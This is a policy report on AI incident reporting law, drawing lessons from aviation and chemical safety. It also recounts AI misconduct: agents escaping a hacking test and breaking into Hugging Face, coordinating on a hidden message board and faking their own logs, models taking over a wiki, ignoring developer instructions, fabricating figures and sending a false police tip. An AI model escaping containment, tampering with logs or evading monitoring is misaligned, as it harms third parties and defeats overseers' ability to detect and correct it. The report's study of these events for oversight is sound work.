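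The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act too. There is a good case for this, but the aviation regulation mainly protects individual staff, whereas the AI Act places the main duty to report on companies. A promise not to use companies' reports against them would protect the party with the most money, perhaps at the expense of people harmed by its product.

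### A handful of developers

NASA can keep the pilot who encountered the pickup truck anonymous because the event could have happened at any of thousands of small airfields. People who report incidents from inside the companies that train the most capable AI models would probably be easier to identify, because there are only a few such companies.

When Hugging Face announced its breach, it didn't know whose AI agents were responsible. Suppose a confidential reporting service had published this the next day: "During a test of hacking skills, a developer's agents escaped through an internal software service." The report names nobody, but only a few developers would have fit the description, and a journalist could quickly have called them all.

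The reporting service could publish less detail. OpenAI's models had also used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers between training exercises that should have been separate. The reporting service could say in one sentence that isolated agents can pass messages through a shared service, and that lesson would apply to every developer. But an engineer who wanted to test for the fault would need to know which shared service the agents had used and how, and those details could identify the company.

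It could also wait and release several cases together. This works better when there are many cases, and when the danger isn't urgent.

Losing anonymity would weaken such a scheme, since Reynard considers confidentiality and use immunity largely intertwined in ASRS. But use immunity could still protect a developer whose identity became known. The US aviation rule covers both a report and information derived from it, so under a similar rule, a regulator that guessed the developer's name would still need other evidence for its case. An AI agency could offer the same protection to a company whose name it already knows.

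Such a promise wouldn't bind customers, investors or competitors, who can also punish a company for admitting a failure. If the agency copied the FAA's conditions, it would have to decide which choices were deliberate. Anthropic's test machines were online because of a misunderstanding, which looks inadvertent. The company left its safeguards off on purpose, so if a rule had required them, a waiver wouldn't cover that decision.

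Organisations that use AI models are much easier to keep anonymous than the companies that build them. If one hospital among thousands reports that an AI agent sorted its scans wrongly, an agency can name the model without identifying the hospital, as NASA does when it names an aircraft model, such as the MD-11, but not the airline.

### Could anyone fill the pilot's role?

Airlines don't send most reports to ASRS. People do, and several groups could do the same for AI:

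| Reporter | What they can see | What they may lose by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | The flight, the cockpit and their own mistakes | Licence or a fine |
| Employee of an AI developer | Logs, training, tests and internal warnings | Job, shares, or a lawsuit over confidentiality |
| Outside evaluator | The tests it runs, and whatever else the developer shows it | Access and future contracts |
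| Hospital or other business customer | Its own settings, and the effects on its work | Reputation, or a lawsuit by patients |
| Ordinary user | The system's answers and what happened afterwards | Usually little, apart from privacy |

Employees of AI developers know the most about AI incidents, but a regulator can't protect them the way the FAA protects pilots. The FAA controls pilots' licences, so it can offer to waive a suspension when a pilot reports. AI engineers don't need a licence from a regulator, and they mostly fear punishment by their employers. Protecting them would take a law against retaliation and a rule that reporting to the regulator doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement.

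An employee may also accuse someone else, unlike the pilot in closed airspace, who reports a personal mistake. An engineer's report that managers ignored a warning is closer to whistleblowing, which NASA keeps out of ASRS. An AI scheme could accept both kinds of report, but the accused managers would want to see the evidence and answer it, which is difficult if the reporter's identity has to stay secret.

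Evaluators are somewhat independent of the developer, and they can report their own errors, as pilots do. Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic used, was part of the misunderstanding that left the machines online. But there are few such companies, and they depend on the developers for work.

Users are numerous enough to stay anonymous and may see harm that the developer never learns about, but they can rarely explain it. Wei and Heim therefore argue for collecting reports from several groups. In one study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, the FAA received reports of 91% of them. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already submitted.

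Pilots also have a personal safety motive for reporting, which AI staff mostly lack. A pilot who finds a misleading chart may have to fly the same approach next week. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was at another company, and the engineers who ran the test were in no danger.

People who don't share the danger also report. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers work on the ground, yet they sent NASA 803 reports in April 2026, about 8% of the total. The small share doesn't prove that they are less willing to report, because many controllers use a separate programme.

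Reynard says people are also motivated by seeing that a report achieves something. NASA returns the strip with a letter of thanks and a copy of its newsletter, and analysts sometimes add a personal note. In its first quarter of operation, the system also sent out 130 bulletins about possible dangers. Billings records 108 replies from the FAA and others, and in 70 cases somebody was taking action. An AI scheme could give its reporters the same evidence that somebody had read their reports.

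### What AI companies disclose now

OpenAI adopted its disclosure policy after outsiders exposed an incident. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

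On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the timetable:

- OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
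- It will take up to 12 business days if the case needs a minor investigation.
- Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes.

Legal, security and other disclosure obligations can delay the release of details in any of these cases. An employee who wants to publish a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

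The first six reports include details that a cautious lawyer might have left out. OpenAI found 27 summaries that an unreleased model had written for itself and that included directions to ignore its developer's messages. Another model searched for other people's leaked passwords to online services, failed to get the data it needed, and made up earnings figures. OpenAI published this without any legal protection comparable to a pilot's. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, said the company hoped to inform shared standards and regulations.

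But nobody outside OpenAI receives the reports first or checks which cases it leaves out. The policy resembles an airline's own programme more than ASRS, and OpenAI has the same temptation to suppress reports as an airline does. In January 2026, OpenAI also published a Raising Concerns Policy that protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures, which may help if the appeal to leadership fails.

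A deadline also matters less if nobody notices the event. OpenAI described the six reports as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before publication. The company may have found it late. Hoefer describes a similar case at Anthropic, where a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company discovered this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October and criticised the delay.

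### Would a candid report help the other side in court?

Hoefer points out that the most useful report is also the most dangerous one for the company that writes it. It explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Another developer could use these details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove negligence. McGregor gave much the same reason why companies don't report to the AI Incident Database.

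An article on the website Independent Australia proposes giving regulators full confidential reports and the public standardised summaries, with rules that treat companies better if they report promptly than if they conceal incidents. Keeping the full reports confidential protects trade secrets and personal data, but it doesn't help a company that fears the regulator.

Another protection is to restrict how courts can use safety reports and analyses while leaving the underlying facts open to everyone. The US law behind the Chemical Safety Board bars people from using the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can still sue and gather their own evidence. Similarly, the FAA does not act on a pilot's report but can act on the radar record. Under such a rule for AI, a family suing over a chatbot's advice could still demand the conversation logs, even if the company's analysis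 of them was protected. If the logs were protected too, a company could put damaging evidence out of reach by sending it to a safety agency.

A company that keeps a failure quiet also takes a legal risk, as the wiki incident shows. Outsiders may discover the failure anyway, and then the company has to explain both the failure and its silence. This risk is smaller for events that leave no trace outside the company, such as an agent almost escaping from a test. Nobody has been hurt in those events, so there is usually no plaintiff, and the public loses least when the reports are protected.

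## What have AI reporting laws taken from these industries?

The first laws on reporting AI incidents resemble the Chemical Safety Board's reporting rule more than anything in aviation. They require companies to report serious harm to the government by a deadline. They mostly leave out near misses, and none of the main laws creates an investigator independent of both the company and the regulator.

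### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report "serious incidents". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, reports to a national authority. Under the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, the event must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

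- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

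These outcomes are defined less precisely than those in aviation or chemical law. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious harm" to health, whereas ICAO's threshold for injuries is 48 hours in hospital. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as the first aim, but a reporting duty that begins with harm can only lead to warnings after someone has been harmed.

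It is unclear which companies Article 73 binds today, because it relies on a test for high-risk systems that does not yet apply. A few days before Article 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including that test, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its date.

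Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of new laws, treats the duty as in force for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system until the test for high-risk systems applies. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle this because it predates the postponement.

The second duty, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This duty took effect in August 2025, and enforcement of the Act began a year later, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

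A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". They match those in Article 73, except that the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories may have to mention related near misses when they report a serious incident, but they do not have to report a near miss on its own.

### California and New York

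California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Companies that develop frontier models, the most powerful kind, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
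- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

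In California, the theft of even the most dangerous model's weights is a critical safety incident only once someone is hurt, unless it fits one of the other categories. API's chemical scheme would treat the theft very differently, because it counts a large enough propane leak as a Tier 1 event even if nobody is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report. An earlier version was broader and covered listed events, such as a model's "escape", that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm.

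| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Near misses | Internal testing | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No | No | The provider, and the authority as enforcer |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | Only as background to a serious incident | Disputed | The provider, and the AI Office as enforcer |
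| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Only some deception by models | Yes, except deception that a test was meant to elicit | No independent body; the Attorney General enforces |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | As in California | As in California | No independent body; the Attorney General enforces |

SB 53 gives the state one other source of information about internal models. Large developers must regularly send it their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These assessments describe what a company expects to go wrong rather than incidents that have already happened.

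### Why California did not require a report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the fourth category phrase by phrase:

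- **Deception.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers. But they may simply have tried every available method without hiding anything from the company.
- **The exception for tests.** OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. The exception therefore arguably doesn't apply.
- **Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little financial damage is a long way from mass injury.

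KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exception more broadly, as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The narrower reading fits the text better because the exception is for tests designed to elicit "this behaviour", meaning deception.

The evidence of deception has become stronger since the hearing and Arnold and Llerena's article. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the breach would probably still fall below the threshold because of the words "materially increased catastrophic risk".

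These words also put the steps in the wrong order. A developer must find out whether its model was deceptive and how much the danger has grown before it knows whether to report. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a report is supposed to help produce that information. Aviation's lists avoid the problem because experts judge the danger after the report arrives.

### Why OpenAI notified the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was required to. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure whether it must report has a reason to do so.

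Legal commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the breach to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future breaches may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

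Whether Article 55 applied may depend on which models took part. There is a good argument that it did if GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on the EU market. A breach by the unreleased model alone would be easier to exclude from the article's scope, even if it did the same damage.

The event must also be a "serious incident". The OECD monitor's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classified it as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act requires such a disruption to be serious and irreversible, which is hard to argue when Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. The Code's phrase "serious cybersecurity breach" fits much better. California has no such category, which is probably the most important difference between the two results.

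European officials may soon have to say how far the reporting duty extends. OpenAI has filed another report, about the German wiki that its agents took over in the spring. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay, as required. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

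### Ortega's test: does the event weaken a claim?

Nuclear power and biological research have reporting rules that would have suited the Hugging Face breach better. Ortega's 2025 proposal, which draws on both fields and on aviation, gives two examples. In 2024 a US nuclear plant had to report that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. A laboratory must report within 24 hours if an engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody comes close to falling ill.

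Ortega doubts that AI staff could apply the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. For example, a developer might learn that someone will use its system to strengthen an attack that overloads a water plant's computers with traffic. The staff on duty may know nothing about water plants, and the definition includes no procedure for deciding what is plausible.

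Under Ortega's proposal, the developer does much of this thinking before release, when it writes its safety argument, or "national security case". The developer might claim that the system can't meaningfully help someone with no cybersecurity training attack critical infrastructure. If staff later find the system guiding such a person through an attack on an electricity substation, the claim is false, and they must report the event within 24 hours.

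Ortega admits that the scheme gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, since an event can't weaken a claim that nobody made. A government agency could counter this by reviewing each case before release and insisting on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But staff would have to decide whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk, which is nearly as hard as deciding what is plausible. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. The procedure is clearest for narrow claims, but those cover the fewest unexpected events.

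The proposal covers only systems that the public can use. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. Without that extension, the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach would have had no case whose claims the breach could weaken.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Public health offers a simpler approach. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people die. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, with three events that call for immediate escalation:

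- an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- somebody copies a model's weights out of the developer's systems;
- the developer loses control of a model.

In these cases the developer can see the event but often not the harm, which happens elsewhere. The police or a hospital may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. If the law requires a report only after someone links the harm to the event, the report may come too late to help.

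Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten cases. Five warranted international escalation, two an alert and three no action. One of the last three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they set aside because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Their triggers don't require proof of harm, but someone still has to establish the role of AI. The test is weak because they applied their own criteria to a small sample, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

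The Hugging Face breach was not among the ten cases, but it would probably have counted as a loss of control. Arnold and Llerena would rather not depend on that term because they consider loss of control hard to prove. They suggest that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard. This would cover more, but staff would also have to judge under pressure what is "most likely to change" that understanding.

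Gomez and colleagues also want reports to combine small events with the same cause. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image, assessed alone, might not reach a high reporting threshold. EU financial law already makes banks add up related computer failures, and its thresholds include 100,000 affected clients and €100,000 in losses. The loss threshold shows that lawmakers can go well below California's $1 billion.

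### Investigators who do not write the rules

After an air accident, the National Transportation Safety Board finds the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine an airline or write a safety rule. Those powers belong to the FAA, which decides whether to follow the recommendations. The Chemical Safety Board works the same way alongside OSHA and the EPA.

Separating investigators from regulators matters most when the regulator is partly at fault. In its report on the Arkema fire, the Chemical Safety Board could point out that the EPA's list omitted reactive chemicals, whereas an EPA investigator would have had to criticise their own agency to do so.

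The EU has strengthened its AI investigators without separating them from the regulator. The July amendment lets the AI Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data, question its staff and appoint outside experts. These powers apply mainly to AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and to large online platforms and search engines. Officials use them to check whether a company has broken the AI Act. They may also learn why a system failed, but a company that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer that information.

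Ortega's proposal would also let one agency both investigate an incident and order every relevant developer to change its practices. The US regulates nuclear power this way. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a research programme, which led to new fire rules in 1980. A single agency can act on its findings without persuading another, but nobody outside it is responsible for checking whether its rules caused an incident.

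In the United States, outsiders could study the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI gave them access. METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. Their work revealed a great deal about the agents but much less about the company. California's Attorney General has also opened an investigation, but as the official who enforces the law.

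Investigators of an air accident don't need the airline's permission, and as Küsters notes, their work includes test flights.

### What would an AI flight recorder hold?

Airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash. One stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and the other records sound in the cockpit. Investigators can use both to compare what the aircraft did with what the crew said and heard, even if nobody survived.

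A recording helps investigators only if someone saves it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Nobody stopped the voice recorder after landing, and because it held only two hours of sound, it recorded over the event before investigators could retrieve the audio.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that AI developers need to preserve both the technical and the organisational context of an incident. For an agent, this would include:

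- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- everything it received, including instructions, files, web pages and messages from other agents;
- everything it wrote and every command it ran;
- its permissions and safeguards at the time, and any recent changes to them;
- who approved the task, and what warnings they had seen.

Much of this may contain users' private data, which is a reason to limit how long companies keep it. But deleting it too soon could destroy evidence. Küsters reports that OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' secret message board, and that an unrelated outage exposed it about two months later. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, those showing how the board began would have been gone by then.

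The AI Act already contains part of a rule for preserving evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later study of an incident's causes. The AI Office can also order companies under its supervision to retain data, but an order issued after an incident can't recover data that was never recorded.

### Can investigators replay the failure?

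Although aircraft investigators can't fly a crashed aircraft again, an AI developer can restart a model from a saved point. When Anthropic restarted its internal research model this way, most of the new runs went differently from the original incident, so a single replay could have been misleading. Investigators need many runs to learn how often the model behaves in a certain way under those conditions.

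The surroundings are harder to restore. Hugging Face has strengthened its defences since July, so a replay would need a copy of its systems as they were then, and a model might notice that the copy was fake. The agents also influenced each other. About 1,200 of them found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Investigators would need the messages an agent had read, in the right order, to replay its choices. They would have to restart hundreds of agents to replay the whole attack, and small early differences could change the outcome.

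The faked logs are a worse problem. A pilot can cut the power to a flight recorder but can't edit what it has stored. An agent with access to its own logs may be able to rewrite them, and investigators who trusted the altered logs would reconstruct events that never happened. Saving a copy of the agent's written reasoning doesn't solve this, because the agent wrote that too.

Developers can reduce the risk by sending records to a separate system that agents can't reach. This may not be enough for agents that can find unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did, so investigators would also want someone else's records to compare. Hugging Face had its own logs of more than 17,000 automated actions, and the German wiki had its edit history. An event that stays inside one company may leave no independent record.

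### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

The September policy brief by GovAI would bring AI law closer to aviation and chemical safety. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Include near misses in mandatory reporting.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
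5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have removed most of the doubt about the Hugging Face breach. The fourth addresses the problem of identifying whose AI system was involved. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. Aviation rarely has this problem because aircraft carry registration marks.

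Reporting takes time, often while engineers are still trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies first send a simple notice and provide the details after the event is over, much as chemical companies do with the Chemical Safety Board. Companies could cover less urgent events in periodic reports. These changes would make reporting less work, but a government would still have to hire people who understand the models to conduct independent investigations.

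Companies also worry that a useful report may reveal how a model works or how to attack it. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and a clause reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, makes officials weigh trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Such rules protect companies but can keep others from learning from incidents. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, even though the federal government may be best placed to act on them. Carrying out GovAI's seventh recommendation would require a way to publish the lessons without the sensitive details.

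California officials have raised the danger of over-reporting. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services defended the reporting threshold, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Europe's list of reportable aviation events is so broad that authorities need a risk score to sort the reports. Too many reports of minor AI failures could similarly make the serious ones hard to find.

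This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a weak one for California's. Anthropic searched its transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. If other developers have similar records, an agency could handle reports of every escape into a real company's systems. Milder events, such as an agent that tries to get past a security barrier and gives up, may be far more common, and nobody knows how many there are. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the list as it learns, so developers could stop reporting a type of event once people understood it well.

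## Does collecting reports make an industry safer?

Reporting takes companies' time and governments' money, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents harm. People who argue for AI incident databases usually cite aviation as proof that it does. Flying became far safer during the same decades that airlines and regulators built up their records of failures. In 2020, McGregor cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

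### Where the 81-fold figure comes from

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* makes this claim and cites a personal blog. In *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)*, Javier (2020) divided deaths in the Aviation Safety Network's accident database by the distance passengers flew. With deaths averaged over five years, the ratio fell from 3,218 deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres in 1970 to 40 in 2019.

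The same post also contains a much smaller figure, an approximately 12-fold fall in fatal accidents per million flights, from 6.35 to 0.51. A year earlier, *Aviation safety evolution (2018 update)* (Javier, 2019) put this fall at 16-fold. The earlier figure was larger because the accident rate was lower in 2018 than in 2019. Fatal accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer in the final year can change the result considerably.

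The two measures differ partly because flights have become longer. Suppose an airline replaces a 500 km flight with a 1,000 km flight that carries as many passengers and is just as likely to crash. Deaths per passenger-kilometre halve, but each passenger faces the same danger as before. Real flights come close to this, because most of the danger is near the ground. According to *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021*, 71% of accidents happened during take-off or landing.

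For someone asking whether the industry learned from its failures, the 12-fold fall is therefore the better figure. It is still a large improvement.

### How much is due to reporting?

Javier's post doesn't mention reporting or give any cause for the improvement. The explanation comes from McGregor's paper, which credits shared databases along with decades of improvements to safety systems and training. The paper does not separate their effects.

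The effect of collecting reports is hard to separate from the effects of other safety changes, even in a single case. The crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974 led to NASA's confidential reporting system, but the FAA also responded by requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. If fewer aircraft hit mountains afterwards, either change could be the reason. Engines, navigation, training and regulation also improved in those years.

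Reporting may also have contributed to some of the other improvements. A pilot's report can show an engineer which warning to redesign or a regulator which procedure to change. In such cases, the report and the resulting change both contributed to safety, and assigning each a percentage of the credit makes little sense.

A better test would compare similar airlines with and without a reporting system. Simply comparing countries would overstate how much reporting improves safety, because countries with good reporting usually also have strong regulators and modern aircraft.

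The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed in 1997, provides somewhat better evidence. It studied thousands of accidents and incidents, chose specific safety measures, and aimed to cut the fatality rate of US airlines by 80% within ten years. In 2007 it reported that the rate had fallen by 83%.

The result is more persuasive than a long downward trend because the team set its target in advance and tied it to particular measures. But the team formed after a spate of crashes, and a rate measured from bad years tends to fall anyway. Other countries were improving too. Hayes finds in *Flying safer than ever* that the number of airline accidents worldwide that killed passengers has halved every ten years for the past 30 years.

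Officials still credit reporting without measuring its effect. In AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said that information sharing had helped reduce the fatal accident rate in private and other non-airline flying, but that the improvement was "flattening out a bit". Randolph has seen many reports lead to changes, so this opinion is some evidence that reporting helps, but it doesn't show how much.

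### Washington, January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a published route along the river, and the airliner was about to land on runway 33, whose approach path crosses that route. Even if both had flown exactly where they should, they might have passed only about 75 feet apart vertically.

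Aviation had plenty of records of this danger. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, lists close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from several reporting systems:

| System | Period | All reports | Close calls near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 16,116 about the airport | 85 |
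| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 about the airport | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 172,518 about the airport's airspace | 90 |
| NASA's confidential system | 1988 to 2024 | Not given | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 24 from all locations | 0 |

Some of these reports may describe the same event, but the NTSB concludes that people reported more than one close call a month in the four years before the collision. Several reports mentioned runway 33, and others described helicopters above their permitted height or a single controller handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, all of which were part of the accident.

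Radar data showed far more close encounters than people had reported. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial flight operations. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. This count is separate from the pilots' 85 reports. Radar can't show whether the pilots could see each other, so many of the wider encounters may have been routine. But nobody regularly counted these encounters before the accident.

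A pattern is easier to find once an accident has shown what to look for. The 85 pilot reports were only about 0.5% of those filed about the airport, so an analyst looking for its worst problem could reasonably have started somewhere else. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all helped review reports, and none of them had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters.

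That excuse is incomplete, because the controllers in the tower did see the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, their working group proposed moving or removing the part of the helicopter route beside the airport. It also proposed marking "hotspots", where a collision was more likely, on the helicopter chart. The FAA rejected the hotspots, saying the term applied to movements on the surface. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why the route wasn't changed.

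The FAA also had software that flagged risky encounters, and it produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) says FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether pilots and controllers had followed the rules. The rules let a helicopter pilot keep clear of an airliner by eye, so two aircraft could pass dangerously close without anyone breaking a rule.

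Other organisations had only part of the information. The Army did not take part in the main data-sharing programme or ask the FAA for its data. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know when their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. This change, which Homendy mentions only briefly, is one of the clearest signs in the case that information can prevent danger when it reaches someone able to act on it.

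The first probable cause the NTSB listed was the FAA's placement of the route, along with its failure to review the route and to act on recommendations. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts. It could have decided to do so at any time since 2013.

The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter by measurable distances and publish every case in a database, which would make the danger easier to see. It also wants the FAA to tell the operators involved while the data still exist, so that people who can respond know about the danger.

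Even a major investigation's recommendations depend on someone accepting them. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB* that the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. One of the 11 concerned equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In a simulation, such equipment warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they actually got. According to *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned in November 2026 of continuing risks at the airport.

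### Texas City and the accident pyramid

Many safety managers learn to think of accidents as a pyramid. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a serious injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People concluded that minor and major events occur in a fixed proportion and have the same causes. If both are true, a company can prevent disasters by reducing its small accidents.

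BP's refinery at Texas City showed how badly safety reporting can fail in a chemical plant. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed fifteen workers and injured about 180 people.

The Chemical Safety Board and an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, both found that BP had mistaken low injury rates for a sign of process safety, meaning control over its hazardous chemicals. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strained backs. Handrails and gloves can reduce these injuries, but they don't prevent a tower from overflowing.

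The refinery also had warnings from small events that did share a cause with the disaster. The same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and most of the tower's recent start-ups had involved abnormally high liquid levels. BP was tracking a different set of small events and did not investigate these start-ups as near misses.

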